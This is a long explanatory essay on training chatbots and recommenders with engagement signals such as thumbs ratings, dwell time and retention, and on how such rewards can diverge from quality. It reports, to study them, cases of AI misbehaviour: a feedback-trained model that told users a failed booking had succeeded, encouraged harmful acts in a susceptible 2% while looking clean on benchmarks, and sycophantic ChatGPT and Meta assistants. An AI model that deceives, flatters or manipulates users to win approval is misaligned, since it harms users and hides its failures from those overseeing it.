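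Nie and colleagues concluded that the models for continuation and thumbs-ups were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning because of four biases that a generator could exploit. The models had looked promising as rewards because, in a small study, they largely agreed with the preference model about which chatbot versions were better.

Users tend to leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, even when the question made that answer possible. The signal model therefore learns to predict no reward for clarifying questions and scores wordy answers above them.

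Users also tend to vote at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye from this pattern, which Nie and colleagues connect to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative votes also varies with the type of conversation. In a hypothetical example, 90% of votes in romantic role-play are positive, but only 60% of votes in requests for images are. A signal model can then predict votes fairly well by recognising romance, without assessing the reply. If the model is used as a reward, it might score a reply that turns an ordinary conversation romantic higher than a better reply that doesn't.

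The mood of the earlier conversation causes a similar problem. A user who was already happy is more likely to approve of the next message, so the signal model relies too much on previous turns. Those turns are the same for every candidate reply, so they can't help to choose between replies. A model that relies on them can predict users' votes accurately and still be nearly useless for deciding what to write next.

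Reinforcement learning would amplify such faults, so Meta used its signal models only in rejection sampling, where they help the preference model rank candidate replies. A bias can still affect which reply is chosen, but the preference model limits how bad that reply can be. Chai similarly chooses among four replies, but Meta trains the next version on the replies it selects, so a small bias could build up over many versions.

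The evidence against the signals is also uneven. Most of the examples concern thumbs ratings, and Nie and colleagues don't report an experiment in which continuation was the only reward. They describe four biases that are good reasons for caution, but they don't measure how much harm each one does.

### What went wrong with version 12

The twelfth version of the chat model looked better offline and then lost 2.9% in depth, but the details suggest that training on behaviour was not itself the problem. Meta compares each new version with the previous one on conversations with real users and on conversations with its own testers and contractors. Its reward models scored version 12 higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. A chatbot that had really improved should have won more than half of the comparisons on both.

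The scores that misled Meta came from preference models trained on annotators' choices. The failure is therefore a warning against optimising too hard for any learned reward, even one based on careful human comparisons. Behavioural signals may also have contributed, since Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as one reason for keeping signal models out of reinforcement learning. They report no test that separates the effect of those signals from that of the preference models.

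Emojis may also have played a part. Their use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and Meta then changed its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data to reduce it. The reward was not the only cause of the rise. When the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

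Meta then adopted a ceiling of 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and versions 13 to 15 stayed under it and raised engagement again. (Another passage in the same paper gives the limit as 70%.) The ceiling may have helped, but Meta had also changed the data and the annotators' instructions. The threshold can only be approximate, because it is based on one failure in eight releases.

### A paper on dwell time without any readers

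None of these four experiments used reading time as a reward. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appears to use it. The paper is about a chatbot that recommends films and other items, and its abstract lists dwell time among the signals that ordinary training fails to capture.

The researchers used time spent on a response as their engagement signal, but they describe it as "emulated", and the paper contains no measured dwell times. The two datasets, ReDial and OpenDialKG, contain written conversations about recommendations, and the researchers trained the chatbot with a simulated user that followed behavioural rules. They combined the emulated time with a classifier's estimate of the change in the user's mood and a measure of how closely each recommendation matched the request.

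Training a small GPT-2 model on this reward raised the paper's measure of user satisfaction by 17.1% on one dataset and 15.8% on the other. But that measure was calculated from gains in engagement and sentiment, two of the reward's three components. Training a model to raise those scores should therefore raise the measure even if users would be no more satisfied.

The gain in recommendation accuracy is less circular. On ReDial, the share of cases with a correct item among the top five suggestions rose from 42.3% to 56.0%, and rewarding simulated dwell time alone raised it to 48.2%. Interpreting the second figure requires knowing how the simulation set dwell time. If it assigned more time to suitable films, dwell time was effectively a relevance label. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that results from simulated feedback don't carry over directly to real use, where a person may spend a long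 time on a recommendation because it is interesting or because it makes no sense.

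## Whether optimising for engagement lowers quality

In Meta's experiment with love reactions, the chatbot that earned 28% more hearts also had a lower helpfulness score. Critics of engagement-based training would have predicted that. Their argument has three premises:

1. Engagement depends partly on quality and partly on other appeal, such as flattery, novelty, habit or a cliffhanger at the end of a reply.
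2. Training raises whatever moves the measure, and the measure doesn't separate quality from other appeal.
3. Other appeal is often cheaper to raise. Any model can call a business plan brilliant, but finding the mistake in it takes skill.

They conclude that training for engagement raises quality by less than it raises engagement, or even lowers it. A small rise in quality would still leave users better off, whereas a fall would mean the product got worse while engagement rose. Their premises support only the conclusion that quality rises by less. For quality to fall, it must also conflict with the other things that make content appealing, and some algebra shows how strong that conflict has to be.

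### How much quality comes with engagement

Suppose that an output's engagement is the sum of its quality $q$ and its other appeal $a$, measured in the same units. A company generates many outputs and keeps the most engaging. For each extra unit of engagement, quality changes on average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(q,\, q+a)}{\operatorname{var}(q+a)} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(q) + \operatorname{cov}(q,a)}{\operatorname{var}(q+a)}.$$

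The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how much outputs differ. The covariance is positive if quality and appeal tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The formula gives the slope of the best straight line for predicting quality from engagement, and it holds at every level of engagement if $q$ and $a$ jointly follow a bell curve.

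Suppose quality and other appeal are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The slope is then $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. Picking the most engaging of four outputs, as Chai's app did, raises engagement by 2.3 units on average and quality by 0.46. Users get better outputs, though most of the gain in engagement comes from other appeal.

Now suppose that the more appealing outputs tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.6. The covariance is $-0.6 \times 1 \times 2 = -1.2$, and the slope is

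$$\frac{1 - 1.2}{1 + 4 - 2.4} \approx -0.08.$$

Picking the best of four now raises engagement by 1.7 units and lowers quality by 0.13. The decline is small, but it could add up if a company repeats the process with every release.

In general, quality falls only if its correlation with other appeal is below $-\sigma_q/\sigma_a$, where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of quality and other appeal. In this example the limit is −0.5, so a weaker negative correlation would slow the improvement in quality but not reverse it. If outputs differ at least as much in quality as in other appeal, the limit is −1 or lower, and selecting for engagement can't reduce average quality. Optimising for engagement therefore lowers quality only when outputs differ more in other appeal than in quality and the more appealing ones tend fairly strongly to be worse.

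The straight line can mislead when other appeal has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose that half of all outputs are good ($q = 1$) and half are bad ($q = -1$), and that, regardless of quality, the chance of other appeal exceeding $s$ is $1/s^3$ for any $s$ of at least 1. The formula gives an apparently favourable slope of 0.57, but the average quality of the outputs a company keeps depends on how selective it is.

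| Engagement required | Share of outputs that pass | Average quality of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 |
| Above 3 | 1 in 14 | 0.78 |
| Above 10 | 1 in 940 | 0.29 |
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 |

To score above 100, a good output needs appeal above 99 and a bad one needs appeal above 101. The chances are 1.03 and 0.97 in a million, so a threshold this high barely separates good outputs from bad ones. Moderate selection does find good outputs, but extreme selection picks those with extremely high appeal and ordinary quality.

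Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. These examples show that the damage can vary a lot. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error in a measure is independent of true value and has a light enough tail, selecting harder on the measure raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no ceiling. It also shows that when the error is heavy-tailed, some trained models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from, even with the usual penalty for drifting from that model. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that one can optimise hard when the tail is light but should hold back when it is heavy. A company's engagement logs record only the sum of $q$ and $a$, so it can't tell from them alone which case it is in.

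### Chips, salad and two selves

The first premise depends on other appeal being separate from quality. Economists might dispute this, because under the principle of revealed preference, people's choices show what they want. If someone talks to a flattering chatbot for an hour when they could close the app, perhaps the flattery is part of what makes the chatbot good. This objection is strongest for entertainment, where a cliffhanger may be good writing. Irvine and colleagues made a similar case for social chatbots.

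In 2020, OpenAI employees argued over whether the companion app Replika should keep using the company's language model, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some employees worried about emotionally dependent users, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted.

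Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, answer the economic objection with the example of a host serving potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who takes eating as proof of enjoyment will refill the bowl in both cases, though the same inference would be much safer with salad.

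Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every item, such as a post or a video, the impulsive self acts first. With probability $m$, which the researchers call moreishness, the item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability $c$. For each item, the user also gives up $w$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The user's welfare in the model includes only the reflective self's gains and losses.

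The reflective self wants $1/(1-c)$ items on average and gains $v-w$ from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another $m/(1-m)$ items on average, which cost $w$ each and bring nothing. Expected welfare $S$ and session length $T$ are therefore

$$S = \frac{v-w}{1-c} - \frac{mw}{1-m}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-c} + \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if $S$ would be negative.

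With $w = 1$ and $v = 1.5$, the model gives these results:

| Content | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.9$, not moreish ($m = 0$) | 10 | 5 |
| $c = 0.9$, $m = 0.5$ | 11 | 4 |
| $c = 0.9$, $m = 0.8$ | 14 | 1 |
| $c = 0.9$, $m = 5/6$ | 15 | 0 |
| $c = 0.9$, $m = 0.9$ | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| $c = 0.93$, not moreish | 14 | 7 |

Two of these products have sessions of 14 items, but one gives its users seven times the welfare of the other. A company that sees only session length can't tell which it has. If it makes its content more and more moreish, sessions get longer until the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest exactly where welfare reaches zero.

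Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If $v$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of $m$, welfare rises from 5 to 6 as $m$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and engagement rises too. Beyond that point, welfare falls while sessions keep getting longer, until they reach 18.6 items and welfare is again zero. So even if engagement and welfare have risen together so far, they may not continue to.

The company in this model wants to help its users, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed. But the model assumes that the reflective self is right, and some people may regret an enjoyable evening only because they think they should have been working. It also assumes that users can predict how a visit will go. Someone who always expects to stay for five minutes might keep returning even though each visit leaves them worse off. The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but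 finding out how often they do requires asking people.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States in February 2023 and asked them about individual tweets. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking system would have shown them. The system predicted how likely a user was to engage with each tweet, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering on it. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

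Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the effect of ranking tweets by engagement instead of by recency.

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
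| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. If we treat stated preference as a measure of quality, the study supports the mild conclusion for tweets in general and the strong one for political tweets. Neither preference result is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.022 and p = 0.005), although the overall gain is tiny. The study didn't measure how much longer these particular users stayed, so we can't use it to estimate a slope for the formula.

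The results weaken the revealed-preference objection, since people spent more time with a ranking whose political tweets they said they wanted less, but they don't show that stated preferences are a better guide. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted, the selection became happier and less angry. Hostile tweets also became rarer, but mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The selection also contained fewer tweets from political opponents, which may be a loss for readers who think quality includes hearing from people they disagree with.

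The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also judged each tweet in a survey, which encourages more reflection than scrolling does. That suits a study of reflective preferences, but people answering surveys may describe themselves as they would like to be.

### What training finds when few users are susceptible

The second premise is that training increases any behaviour that raises the measure. But training can only amplify behaviour that the model already produces, and a model with good safety training might never encourage someone to take drugs. Most users would also give such a reply a low rating. For both reasons, one might expect training on user feedback not to increase harmful behaviour.

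Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users who gave thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model held new conversations, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback.

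In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Before training, the model rarely encouraged them, but it learned to within a few rounds.

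The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way and had the other 98% reward sound advice. The model learned to use background details about each user to tell the groups apart. It encouraged the susceptible users and gave the rest sound advice. In most tests, susceptible users were described as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result held without that clue. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

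An average over users would hide this harm too. If quality fell by one standard deviation for 2% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations. An A/B test would need about 39,000 users per version to detect that with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The company would also have to be measuring quality, because its feedback figures would have improved.

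Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. The reward was also based on approval, and training on conversation length might teach a model something else. They found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old. The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that a sensible majority of users protects everyone else, because a model that can recognise its users can treat them differently.

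A small minority can also be a lot of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That is equivalent to 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. A group that large can have almost no effect on an average, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms.

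### Whether people come back

The third premise is correct that flattery is easy to produce, but flattery may not keep people engaged for long. Compliments become tiresome, novelty fades by definition, and people resent a story that never resolves its cliffhangers. A chatbot that gives correct answers, however, remains useful. Quality can also be easy to improve while a product is bad. A chatbot that ignores half of each question would gain more engagement by reading the whole question than by learning to praise it.

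This objection is a reason to measure retention instead of time. Someone who gets an answer in three seconds adds almost nothing to time spent, but may come back tomorrow because the answer was good. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so a return tells us something about welfare that session length doesn't. In Chai's A/B test, of the three versions with a signal model, the one with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention.

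Data from an earlier chatbot also suggests that the two measures can conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) examined the complete chat logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a companion chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. The tenth of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions, and the tenth with the most sessions exchanged fewer messages in each.

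The way the researchers counted sessions could have created part of this pattern, so it doesn't establish that long conversations wore people out. A session ended when the user was silent for more than 30 minutes, so an evening of continuous chat counted as one long session, while the same amount of chat with breaks counted as several short ones. Averages are also less stable for people with only one or two sessions, so they are more likely to land in the top tenth by chance. Zo's poor memory could also explain some of the pattern, because it kept little more than a few keywords from earlier messages, and people who had confided in it found the next day that it had forgotten everything.

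Some groups scored high on both measures. The researchers sorted users by apparent motive, leaving out the 26% who soon lost interest.

| Apparent motive | Average number of sessions | Average exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 |
| Testing what Zo could do | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Games and other set features | 3.3 | 7.5 |

Many of the users who wanted friendship seemed to be young people who complained of having no friends or being bullied. Their frequent visits may mean that Zo helped them, or only that they had nobody else to talk to. Retention doesn't show which, because it depends as much on a person's need for company as on the quality of the company.

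Retention also depends on when a company measures it. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu et al., 2024), another paper from Chai Research, compared chatbots by the share of new users who were active on each day over 30 days. A chatbot based on the open model Vicuna retained fewer users at first than the control but lost them more slowly, so a test that ended early would have understated how well it retained users relative to the control.

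Lu and colleagues nevertheless prefer time spent to retention. They argue that retention may not match what a chatbot's makers care about, and that good conversations hold people's attention for longer. Time spent is a reasonable measure of how captivating a chatbot is, but using it to measure quality assumes the point in dispute, because moreish content also holds attention for longer.

Retention has a deeper weakness in the two-selves model, where users return as long as a visit is worth slightly more than nothing. A company can therefore lengthen sessions until its users get almost no benefit, without losing any of them. Retention protects users from content that makes them worse off, if they can judge this for themselves, but it doesn't push their welfare much above zero.

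### ChatGPT's yardsticks

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It adds that less time in the product often means the product worked, and that people will subscribe for longer if it helps them. A subscription business has less reason to prolong each visit than one whose advertising revenue grows with time spent.

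Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how return visits affected OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to continue conversations and to flatter, but OpenAI released the sycophantic update and soon withdrew it.

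Users therefore returned more to the worse version, at least during the test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how long the test lasted or how large the difference was. Users might have lost interest in HH after a month of compliments, and the loud complaints after its release suggest that many would have. But OpenAI had to choose a version before it could find out. Choosing the best of a handful of versions is also fairly mild selection, so it probably contributed less to the flattery than the training on thumbs ratings.

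The appeal of sycophancy doesn't seem to have worn off for some users. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some users returned to ChatGPT every day for many hours through the spring and summer. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases have no comparison group, so they can't show how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis, but they do show that people can return to a chatbot every day and still come to severe harm.

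A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have isolated them, or isolated people might have used it more. Either way, a company that treated heavy use as a sign of satisfaction would have been wrong about these people.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, was less validating, and psychiatrists at Stanford University judged it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year. This goal is consistent with what OpenAI had said in August, since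 daily use reflects whether people return. But daily use had changed from a sign of usefulness into a target, which the company could meet by making ChatGPT either more useful or more flattering. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence than interviews with employees, because they can bring out internal documents that show which measures a company used and what it knew about them. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven other parties sued in November. The suits, which were still pending when PolitiFact reported on them, alleged wrongful death and negligence, among other claims.

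### When engagement and quality rise together

The argument is weakest for products whose users can check the results. A friendly tone doesn't make broken code run, so coding assistants probably differ much more in quality than in other kinds of appeal. In that case the formula gives a slope close to 1, and the slope cannot be negative, however strongly quality and appeal conflict. Hidden faults such as security holes are an exception.

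Companionship has the opposite features. Chatbots can vary greatly in how affectionate, flattering or dramatic they are, and users have no way to test a comforting reply. The most engaged users may also have the most to lose. Engagement could still rise with quality, as it presumably does when a chatbot starts remembering what users told it the day before, but a company would need other evidence to know whether quality had improved.

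Music probably lies in between. Most people play a song because they enjoy it, so what they choose on impulse is usually what they would choose on reflection, and a listener who gets tired of a catchy chorus loses very little. A music generator that optimises for engagement is more likely to become monotonous than harmful. The risk is greater for a service that plays new clips automatically, since a session can continue out of habit or after the listener has fallen asleep.

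Twitter's results suggest that the relation between engagement and quality can vary within one product, because ranking by engagement chose tweets that users welcomed slightly more overall but political tweets that they welcomed less. A general chatbot has a wider range of uses, and the same person may ask it to fix a spreadsheet and later to talk about a divorce. Engagement could rise as quality improves in the first conversation and as it declines in the second, and a single figure for daily use would combine the two.

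## Ways to correct and limit behavioural rewards

A company that trains on behaviour can correct the labels, tie them to a better measure of quality, limit how strongly training optimizes for them, or watch for signs that training has gone wrong. Each remedy addresses a different fault, so correcting for track length, for example, does not reduce flattery.

### Comparing plays of similar length

Seconds played favour long items, and completion rates favour short ones. Zhan and colleagues, who documented the drift towards long videos at Kuaishou, deal with this by comparing each play only with plays of videos of similar length. They sort the videos into groups by length and replace each watch time $t$ with

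$$q = \hat{\Phi}_k(t),$$

the share of plays in length group $k$ that lasted no longer than $t$.

Suppose that five plays of four-minute tracks lasted 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 seconds, and five plays of 30-second clips lasted 10, 20, 30, 30 and 30 seconds. Three of these plays compare as follows:

| Play | Seconds | Completion rate | Rank within its length group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute track, left after a minute | 60 | 25% | 60% |
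| 30-second clip, left after 20 seconds | 20 | 67% | 40% |
| 30-second clip, played to the end | 30 | 100% | 100% |

The track comes first by seconds played and last by completion rate. By rank it comes between the two clips, which seems fair, because a minute was a typical play for a track of that length and 20 seconds was short for a clip.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on 135 million held-out plays. When a model predicted seconds directly, it put 63.8% of pairs of plays by the same user in the right order. Predicting ranks instead raised this to 65.6% with all the videos in one group, and to 66.9% with 30 groups, the best result. More than half of the gain therefore came from replacing seconds with ranks rather than from correcting for length. Accuracy fell with 100 groups because each group had too little data.

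In a one-day live test, the method raised total watch time by 0.75%, compared with about 0.1% for a typical improvement at Kuaishou. The result was a success for the company but is weak evidence about quality, because the researchers wanted more watch time. They converted the predicted ranks back into seconds before choosing videos, which preserved the natural advantage of long videos. A trainer who wants to measure preference should use the predicted ranks without converting them.

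Ranks also hide any real difference between the groups. If a generator's long tracks are much better than its short ones, an average track of either length still ranks in the middle of its own group. A generator that chooses its own track length could also raise its reward by moving to a length at which the logged tracks happen to be poor. Trainers can prevent this by fixing the length before they compare two outputs. Grouping by length also cannot detect whether a listener has fallen asleep.

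### Randomising what people see

Position effects need a different correction, which is to randomise the order. Suppose that 55% of people prefer clip A to clip B, but whichever clip plays first gains ten percentage points. If A always plays second, it gets 45% of the votes and loses. If the order is random, A gets 65% in half the cases and 45% in the other half, which averages to the correct 55%. Nie and colleagues do the same with a reward model that compares two replies in a single input. They put the better reply first or second at random so that the model can't learn to favour a position.

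Randomising can also separate what an output causes from what merely accompanies it. When Meta's assistant kept saying goodbye, for instance, the company could have randomly sent either a reply with a farewell or the same reply without one. The difference in heart rates would have measured the effect of the farewell itself. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, state the general condition. If a system chooses action $a$ using only the recorded state $S$ and chance, and every action has some probability of being chosen, then

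$$P(Y \mid A = a,\, S) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(A = a),\, S),$$

so the logged response $Y$ shows what the action does.

Spotify, where the research took place, also tested the effect of withholding a recommendation. It picked a new podcast for each user but hid the recommendation from a random group. People in that group were about a tenth as likely to discover the podcast, so Spotify could credit nearly all such discoveries to its recommendations.

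When a company chooses outputs at random, some users get one it expects to be worse. A chatbot can also write far more replies than anyone could test, so the company has to randomise a feature, such as the farewell, or a whole model version. Even if an experiment showed that a farewell causes users to give more hearts, that would not show that it was a good reply.

### Predicting a better measure from behaviour

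A random survey measures opinion directly, but only for the people who answer. A company can extend the results by fitting a model that predicts survey answers from behaviour, then applying it to every log. It could do the same with verified outcomes, such as whether a booking was correct.

The method works only to the extent that satisfied and dissatisfied users behave differently. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) notes that many newsletter readers look at the headlines and click on nothing, so their satisfaction may not show in their behaviour. It therefore recommends surveys. A predictor would give all the readers who click on nothing the same average score.

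Statisticians call a measure that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate, as when a drug trial measures blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Let $S$ be the behaviour, $X$ what the company already knew about the user, and $Y$ the outcome it cares about. The prediction

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

is a surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions that let a company use it to compare two versions of a product. Besides random assignment of users to versions, there are two:

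- Surrogacy: once $S$ and $X$ are known, the version a user had provides no further information about $Y$.
- Comparability: behaviour and outcome are related in the new experiment as they were in the data used to fit the index.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies surrogacy to subscription discounts. It assumes that a discount affects whether readers stay only through what they read and pay in the short term. This assumption would fail if the discount also led readers to wait for the next one.

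A newly trained chatbot can break both assumptions. Suppose a company surveys users of its old model and finds that 80% of those who came back the next day were satisfied, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The new model brings more people back by ending its answers with a promise of something better tomorrow.

| | Users who return | Satisfied among those who return | Satisfied among the rest | Satisfied overall |
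|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| New model, as the index predicts | 60% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| New model, in fact | 60% | 60% | 50% | 56% |

The index predicts a six-point rise in satisfaction when satisfaction has fallen by six points. Training is more likely than ordinary product changes to cause this kind of error because it searches for replies with high predicted scores, including replies for which the old relation between the index and satisfaction no longer holds. A fresh survey with 1,000 replies would catch the error, since its margin of error of about three points is small enough to distinguish the actual 56% from the predicted 68%.

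A change of task alone can weaken a predictor. Kongsilp trained a small model to classify users' reactions, using labels from a larger model, and set it to misclassify no more than 3% of rejections as approval. He then retrained it nine times, each time leaving out one type of task and testing on that type. This error rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.1% and was highest for booking and ordering.

### Spotify's 60-day measure

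The best-documented use of a delayed outcome comes from Spotify. Its home screen used to recommend the podcast a user was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues found that these were often not the podcasts people kept listening to, so they added a prediction of how many days the user would return to the show over the following two months. The score for show $a$ became

$$\underbrace{P(\text{first listen} \mid \text{shown})}_{\text{clickiness}} \times \big(1 + \underbrace{u^{\top}\theta_a}_{\text{stickiness}}\big),$$

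where $u$ describes the user's tastes and $\theta_a$ is fitted to the return days of people who had already discovered the show. A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and one expected return day scores 0.2. A show with a 6% chance and nine return days scores 0.6 and wins.

To get enough data, the team pooled everyone who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, through either a recommendation or a search. This relies on surrogacy, the assumption that how people found a show doesn't affect their later listening once they have tried it. The predictions matched the listening in the live test almost perfectly, although the assumption is open to doubt because people who search for a podcast presumably want it more.

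That test gave each user in 12 markets one recommendation and followed them for 60 days. The results cover the 63% of users for whom the four methods under test did not all pick the same show. Compared with the old method, the new one led fewer people to try the recommended show, but average listening to it over the 60 days rose by 81%. A larger test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. By week eight, total podcast listening in the app was 1.7% higher. This increase is much smaller because it is measured across all podcasts, however users found them. The gain took weeks to build up, so an earlier measurement would have understated it.

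The method has nothing to learn from when a show is new. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, solved this by updating the prediction every day as listening data arrived, using older shows to learn how the first days relate to the full 60 days. In simulations on Spotify data, relying only on whether people returned the next day worked badly, however long the system ran. In a live test against the earlier 60-day method, the daily updates raised the number of days people listened per recommendation shown by over 50% for recent releases and 7% for all shows. First listens across all shows fell slightly.

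A music generator could copy the idea by rewarding songs that people come back to. But thousands of people may try one podcast, while a generated song may only ever have one listener. The trainer would have to predict from the sound whether people would come back to a song, or compare whole versions of the model. The three live tests are good evidence that first listens are a poor guide to lasting habits. But all three measured success by listening, so they don't establish whether people would endorse those habits.

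### How often short tests mislead

Most specialists who run such tests do not think short-term measures are usually wrong, although Spotify's results could suggest this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that it is rare for a change to help in a short test but hurt in the long run. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which predictions made after 14 days were consistent with the results after 63 days in 95% of cases. Precision for launch decisions was lower, at 79%, so about one in five of the versions that looked worth launching after 14 days no longer did after 63.

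The experts named changes to content quality as one of the few cases in which effects do reverse. Their examples include these:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms, such as one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the control group's after three months |
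| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the control group's after a year |

In all three examples, a short test would have favoured the lower-quality version. The examples are selected, and their later results are also measures of engagement. They suggest that better content can eventually make up for the engagement it loses at first, but that a company would have to wait months to find out.

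Sigerson and colleagues prefer surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary logs. People with more free time use a product more this week and are also more likely to be using it in six months, so logs exaggerate how much current use leads to later use. Experiments avoid this problem because random assignment makes free time similar across groups. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are behaviours in its index, and few have enough. Teams can also game a surrogate learned this way. If activity after seven days predicted activity after 60 in past tests, a team could raise seven-day activity by sending a notification every seven days, with no benefit later.

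### A weighted sum or a floor

Training optimises a reward just as strongly when its labels are better. Most trainers combine rewards in a weighted sum, as Meta did with hearts and helpfulness, so enough engagement can make up for any loss of quality. The alternative is to maximise engagement only among answers whose quality is above a set minimum.

| | Quality | Engagement | Sum with equal weights | Quality of at least 7? |
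|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| Answer B | 5 | 9 | 14 | No |

B has the higher sum, but the floor excludes it, so A is chosen. Doubling the weight on quality would also put A ahead, by 20 to 19. But if B's engagement rose to 20, B would have the higher weighted sum again, while the floor would still exclude it.

Trainers can put a floor under average quality by adjusting the weight during training. With $e$ for engagement, $q$ for quality and $q_{\min}$ for the floor, they maximise

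$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,e + \mu\,(q - q_{\min})\,\big],$$

raising $\mu$ while average quality is below the floor and lowering it towards zero while quality is above. This spares them from guessing the right weight in advance.

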